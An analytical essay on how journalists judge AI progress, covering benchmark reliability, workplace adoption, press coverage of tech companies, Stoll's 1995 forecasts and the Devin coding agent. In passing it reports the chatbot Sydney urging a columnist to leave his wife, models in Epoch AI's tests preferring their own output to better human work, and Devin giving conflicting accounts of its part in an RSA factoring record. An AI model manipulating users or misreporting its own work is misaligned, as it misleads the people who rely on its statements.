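Marcus's oldest complaint is that the models fail unpredictably. In late 2024, in *Not on the Best Path*, he told Hoffmann about a test in which an AI would watch a new film and explain why the characters did what they did, or why a line was funny. He thought LLMs might sometimes manage this, but far less reliably than the average person.

Two years later, researchers at Google found the same kind of weakness on much simpler questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models of the 18 they tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers counted a question only if a model got it right repeatedly and also got close variants right, the average for the five fell to 86%, which means they were unreliable on about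 one question in seven. The failure rate in everyday use is presumably lower, given how the researchers chose the questions.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. This fits the idea that the method behind the recent gains works better in some areas than others. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show the worst. Levy and Angwin disagreed in much the same way, as he was impressed by the models' best work and she was counting their failures.

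In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on longer tasks. Its staff took the tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at a first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

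GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's own benchmark index. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the 17-point gap is a good reason not to treat the ECI table above as a measure of usefulness at work.

### From ability to use and profit

Marcus's argument is now mainly financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the models may be improving but doubts they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing. He says his predictions of price wars and elusive profits for AI companies have come true, but admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

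An AI company's losses are weak evidence of whether its customers are benefiting. We need figures on use to judge that, and these have risen far less than the test scores. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

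This is a lot of use for such a young technology, but it is still well short of transformative, because opening a chatbot a few times a year does not change someone's job much.

The evidence on profit is weaker still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. If better models quickly improved business results, we would expect that share to be rising. Perhaps companies are slow to reorganise their work, or staff use the time they save to check the output. Competition could also be forcing companies to pass the savings on to customers. We can't tell from McKinsey's figure which of these explanations is right. And because it counts companies that report any effect, it would also stay flat if the same 37% were gaining far more each year.

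## Whether journalists should believe predictions

Angwin replied to Levy on *On the Media*, a programme from the New York radio station WNYC. She told Loewinger that journalists shouldn't try to predict the future and that "our role is to assess the present and the recent past". By that standard, Levy's column would be a mistake even if he was right about everything that happened after May 2024, because his case depended on models that nobody could yet test.

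### How company claims reach readers

The best reason for such a strict rule is that reporters had fallen for Silicon Valley's claims before. Sam Harnett covered technology for KQED in San Francisco in 2015 and later wrote a paper about how the press had helped gig companies such as Uber and Lyft. Harnett told Loewinger that reporters filing quick stories, including Harnett, had picked up the industry's vocabulary without thinking. One example was "rideshare," which describes a paid ride as sharing.

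Harnett also blamed first-person reviews and founder interviews. In a first-person review, the reporter tries the service and describes the experience. Harnett thought even a critical review gave the company free advertising, because it presented the service as totally new. Founder interviews cast an entrepreneur as a hero who overcomes adversity, so the audience wants the company to succeed. In a 2018 NPR interview, for example, the host asked Lyft co-founder John Zimmer how long it had taken to overcome the "regulatory challenges".

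Other stories featured workers with unusually high earnings. The Washington Post repeated Uber's claim that its New York drivers made about $90,000 a year. The Federal Trade Commission later found that Uber had exaggerated what drivers could earn in some cities and sent drivers nearly $20 million from a settlement.

Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, saw the same habits in coverage of AI. In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation with a chatbot that called itself Sydney and urged him to leave his wife. Marx objected that Roose wrote as if the chatbot had thoughts and feelings. Loewinger suggested that such outbursts from a heavily funded product were still news. Marx agreed that they could be, but thought reporters had to explain what the software was really doing.

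Two months later, *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google program had adapted to Bengali, the language of Bangladesh, without any training in it. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that, according to Google's documents, the company had trained the program on Bengali text.

The claims about drivers' pay and Bengali were both about the present, and reporters could have checked them. They are good evidence that Angwin is right to insist on checking, but they don't show that journalists should avoid predictions.

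Another argument against repeating companies' predictions is that they can affect what happens. Harnett said that gig companies grew quickly, with the help of favourable coverage, until they were "too big to regulate". In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the academic Dave Karpf gives the example of Elon Musk advising against high-speed rail on the grounds that his tunnelling company would soon make trains irrelevant. Karpf sees this as an attempt to block a public project that would compete with Musk, rather than a real prediction. A reporter who repeats such a claim without comment helps that attempt, intentionally or not.

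### Levy's defence of access

In May 2025 an interviewer for the *Columbia Journalism Review* put a version of this criticism to Levy, saying that some journalists believe any coverage of AI companies that isn't explicitly critical ends up promoting them. Levy answered that he didn't think AI was overhyped, though its dangers were real. He said he didn't need a publicist to tell him that LLMs were a big deal, because "all you have to do is use them".

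Levy argues that access to companies produces facts that people on any side can use. For a profile of Anthropic, he sat in on meetings and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. He hadn't planned to write much about how the staff used Claude, the company's model, but it kept coming up. For a story about Microsoft, he asked for interviews about its anticompetitive behaviour towards Slack, a smaller rival. He argued that critics can cite what the companies told him, and he also interviews critics.

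This is a good defence of having some reporters inside AI companies, since outsiders could not have learned most of this. But the companies choose whom to let in. Levy told CJR that AI companies open up because it is in their interest, and that his reputation for fair stories helps him. After his book on Facebook, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would get such access again. A reporter can also learn only so much by watching. Staff who mention Claude in every meeting clearly find it useful, but that doesn't show how often it makes mistakes.

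Levy appeals to the experience of using the models, which is evidence about the present and so meets Angwin's standard, but is also a kind of first-person review. Someone who spends an afternoon with a chatbot can learn that it does things computers couldn't do before, which was the point of Levy's talking-dog joke, but can't learn how often it would fail over a year of work.

His predictions are harder to judge. In September 2025 he told TWiT that AI could be the biggest turning point in technology so far, bigger than the internet, and that he expected significant improvement. He thought that even if progress was slow, people would need several years just to begin exploiting the models they already had. He had declined to give CJR any time frames, but thought that in forty years the world would be less recognisable to us than today's would be to someone from 1985. He may well be right about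 that, but it can't be checked until 2065.

### What each rule leaves out

Angwin found her own rule hard to follow. Her suggestion that generative AI might turn out like the Roomba was a hedged forecast. On the radio, she also praised a prediction by Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, that AI would take years to get as smart as cats. She joked that she should have run his post instead of her column.

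She also asked whether AI was worth the energy it uses. The answer depends partly on the future, because companies build data centres for demand they hope will come. Readers choosing a degree or voting on AI regulation also need some view of the next few years. If journalists won't offer one, readers will mostly get theirs from the companies.

Her wording does leave room for reporting on trends. In May 2024, a reporter could have described the recent jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without predicting anything. But somebody still had to judge whether the improvement would continue, and a report on GPT-4's failures alone would not have helped readers do that.

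Assuming that a product will improve can be expensive. Karpf describes ShotSpotter, which uses microphones on buildings and utility poles to locate gunfire. In 2012 The New York Times covered it as part of a wave of advances in policing, while noting some worries about privacy. Police departments spent millions on it, believing it would get better. In 2024 the newspaper reported on an audit that found it was wasting New York officers' time. Karpf grants that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter. Still, whether a product will improve depends on the product, and a buyer should ask for evidence that its error rate is falling.

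A useful forecast names an event and a date. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. He was wrong, but at least everyone could tell. (Karpf suspects that people will give Hinton full credit even if it takes twenty years.)

Giving a probability is better still, because readers can then score the forecaster. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.81, while one who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

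By this measure, Levy's prediction about law exams would score almost perfectly, but so would almost everyone else's. To learn whether Levy is a better forecaster than Angwin, we would need forecasts on which they differed.

Sceptics get their forecasts wrong too. When GPT-5 was late and o1 was new, Karpf judged that Marcus had been right, because OpenAI seemed to be giving up on sheer scale. But o1 was the start of a period of faster progress. Karpf proposes being less forgiving of wrong predictions when more money and power are behind them. That is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but not whose forecast is more likely to be right.

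### Clifford Stoll in 1995

Levy used Clifford Stoll as a cautionary example of bad forecasting. Stoll, an astrophysicist, had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker, so he knew the internet well. His essay appeared in the issue of Newsweek dated 27 February 1995, the year Levy joined the magazine. Elon University, which keeps a database of old predictions, gives the print headline as "The Internet? Bah! Why Cyberspace isn't and Never Will Be Nirvana".

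Stoll's worst mistakes were about commerce. He answered the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet with "Uh, sure", and he scoffed at booking flights and restaurant tables online. In a book that year, he also wrote that video-on-demand would remain a dream and that his telephone would not merge with his computer. Amazon was selling books online within months (The 1995 Blog, *‘The Internet?*, 2015), and Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of the year.

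Stoll was more accurate about what the internet would be like for its users. He complained of harassment, anonymous threats and a "wasteland of unfiltered data", and said that computer networks isolate people from one another. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) describes how Newsweek later marked his errors in red. The magazine still accepted his point about the lack of human contact and called the one about isolation "semi-true". Stoll also doubted that digital networks would make government more democratic, which now looks much wiser than his remarks about shopping.

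Judgments of Stoll also depend on when they are made. In 2010, fifteen years after he mocked the idea of working from home, Outside the Beltway's *Why the Internet Will Fail* noted that managers were still suspicious of it. In 2017, Newsweek wrote that the prediction he had mocked had "fully happened".

Much of what Stoll said about 1995 was accurate. Reading a book on a clunky computer was unpleasant, and hardly anyone would have taken a laptop to the beach. He was wrong to assume that these things would stay true. That assumption broke Angwin's rule, and he would have had much less to apologise for if he had followed it. Levy's comparison is therefore strongest against her remark about the Roomba and very weak against her complaints about how GPT-4 performed in 2024.

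Stoll admitted his mistake in a 2010 comment, which Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later* reproduces. He explained that he had been trying to speak against the claim that the internet would solve our problems. He was right to reject that claim as false hype, but he also dismissed many smaller claims that turned out to be true.

Stoll's doubts proved wrong, but some big promises about technology have failed. Web3 is the usual example, and Levy gave another on TWiT. He said Mark Zuckerberg had predicted that virtual reality would become the next big computing platform within ten years of buying the headset maker Oculus, but more than ten years had passed and it hadn't. We can't work out the odds for AI from famous cases like these. We would have to list big promises before knowing how they turned out, then count how many came true.

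The critic Max Read asked for something better than an analogy when he said in CJR's *Q&A* (2025) that he would love to see a prominent believer explain why AI would transform the world when crypto had not. Levy's remark about using the models is a partial answer. ChatGPT already had a huge number of users by May 2024, and they weren't using it hoping to resell it at a higher price. That sets AI apart from Web3, which Siegler thought was largely about quick money, and it is better evidence than Stoll's mistakes.

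Siegler thought a bubble was forming in AI funding, but that the technology could still be real. When a bubble bursts, he argued, "what's real is what's left", and new companies build on it. The internet fits this pattern, since people kept shopping online after technology shares crashed in 2000. So a reporter who shows that investors are overpaying for AI companies hasn't refuted Levy, and a brilliant model doesn't justify any particular share price. Siegler also told consumers that they needn't worry about the bubble, which seems too relaxed, at least for people with pensions in technology shares or whose work depends on a start-up's product.

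### Devin, from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an AI agent that it called the first AI software engineer and said could complete programming tasks on its own. Few outsiders could try it, so reporters relied mostly on Cognition's videos. Angwin told Loewinger that the press had written about Devin as if it were totally real. She mentioned a "breathless" Bloomberg article and a WIRED story with a headline about AI agents being the future.

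One video showed Devin doing a job from Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience, did the same job in 36 minutes. Timestamps in Cognition's video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours. Brown also found that Devin had been fixing errors it had made itself. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that he found Devin never completed the job Cognition had advertised. Brown regularly used an AI coding assistant, and his objection was to people lying about what the tools could do.

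Devin's frequent failures are more damaging than the six hours. An agent that works unattended for six hours could still save a programmer time if the result is right. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, an account of testing the product, describes a job that took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's attention, and the code worked. But TweakTown's headline figure, from a later test, was that Devin failed 85% of its tasks.

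By 2026 Devin was far more useful. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 63,599 public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from Devin over eight weeks that summer. People merged 60.3% of them. This figure isn't comparable to the success rate in the earlier test, because people may fix a change before merging it or accept poor code in a small personal project. Still, people accepted a lot of work from an agent that had recently failed most of the tasks testers gave it.

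On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a 1991 challenge, by finding the two primes that multiply to make it. The difficulty of doing this for much larger numbers protects much of online communication. The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since 2020, and a member of the team behind it expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computing.

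Devin's part in this was unclear at first. Lu said he had used "good old paper and pencil", and neither he nor Cognition answered a Scientific American reporter's questions. In *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the reporter concluded that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted that Devin had given conflicting accounts. The reporter also guessed that Lu had tried primes at random, which would have been hopeless because there are more than 10^127 primes of that length.

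*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) gives a different account, in which Lu used Devin to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke Lu's record with Claude sixteen days later.

Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes, which makes it much better evidence than a promotional video. But the multiplication doesn't show how much of the work Devin did, and Lu was an experienced factoring enthusiast whose employer sells Devin. Even so, adapting complicated software to new hardware is real engineering, and Cognition had claimed two and a half years earlier that Devin could do that kind of work.

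In the spring of 2024, Angwin's rule was the right advice for readers judging the product on sale. A manager who followed it would not have replaced a programmer with Devin. But the rule would have been much less useful to a student deciding whether to become a programmer.

Levy's approach would have served the student better, since agents did become important. The WIRED headline that Angwin mocked has held up well as a prediction, though it was no reason to trust Cognition's video. But "it will get better" came without a date or a probability, so the student could not have used it to judge whether to expect useful agents in two years or in twenty.

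A reporter could have done both jobs in one article by printing Brown's timings next to a forecast. Suppose the forecast had given a 40% chance that, by the end of 2026, people would be merging more than half of Devin's public pull requests. Going by that summer's figures, this would have happened, and the forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.36. That is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so readers would also have learned that the reporter had been a little too sceptical.
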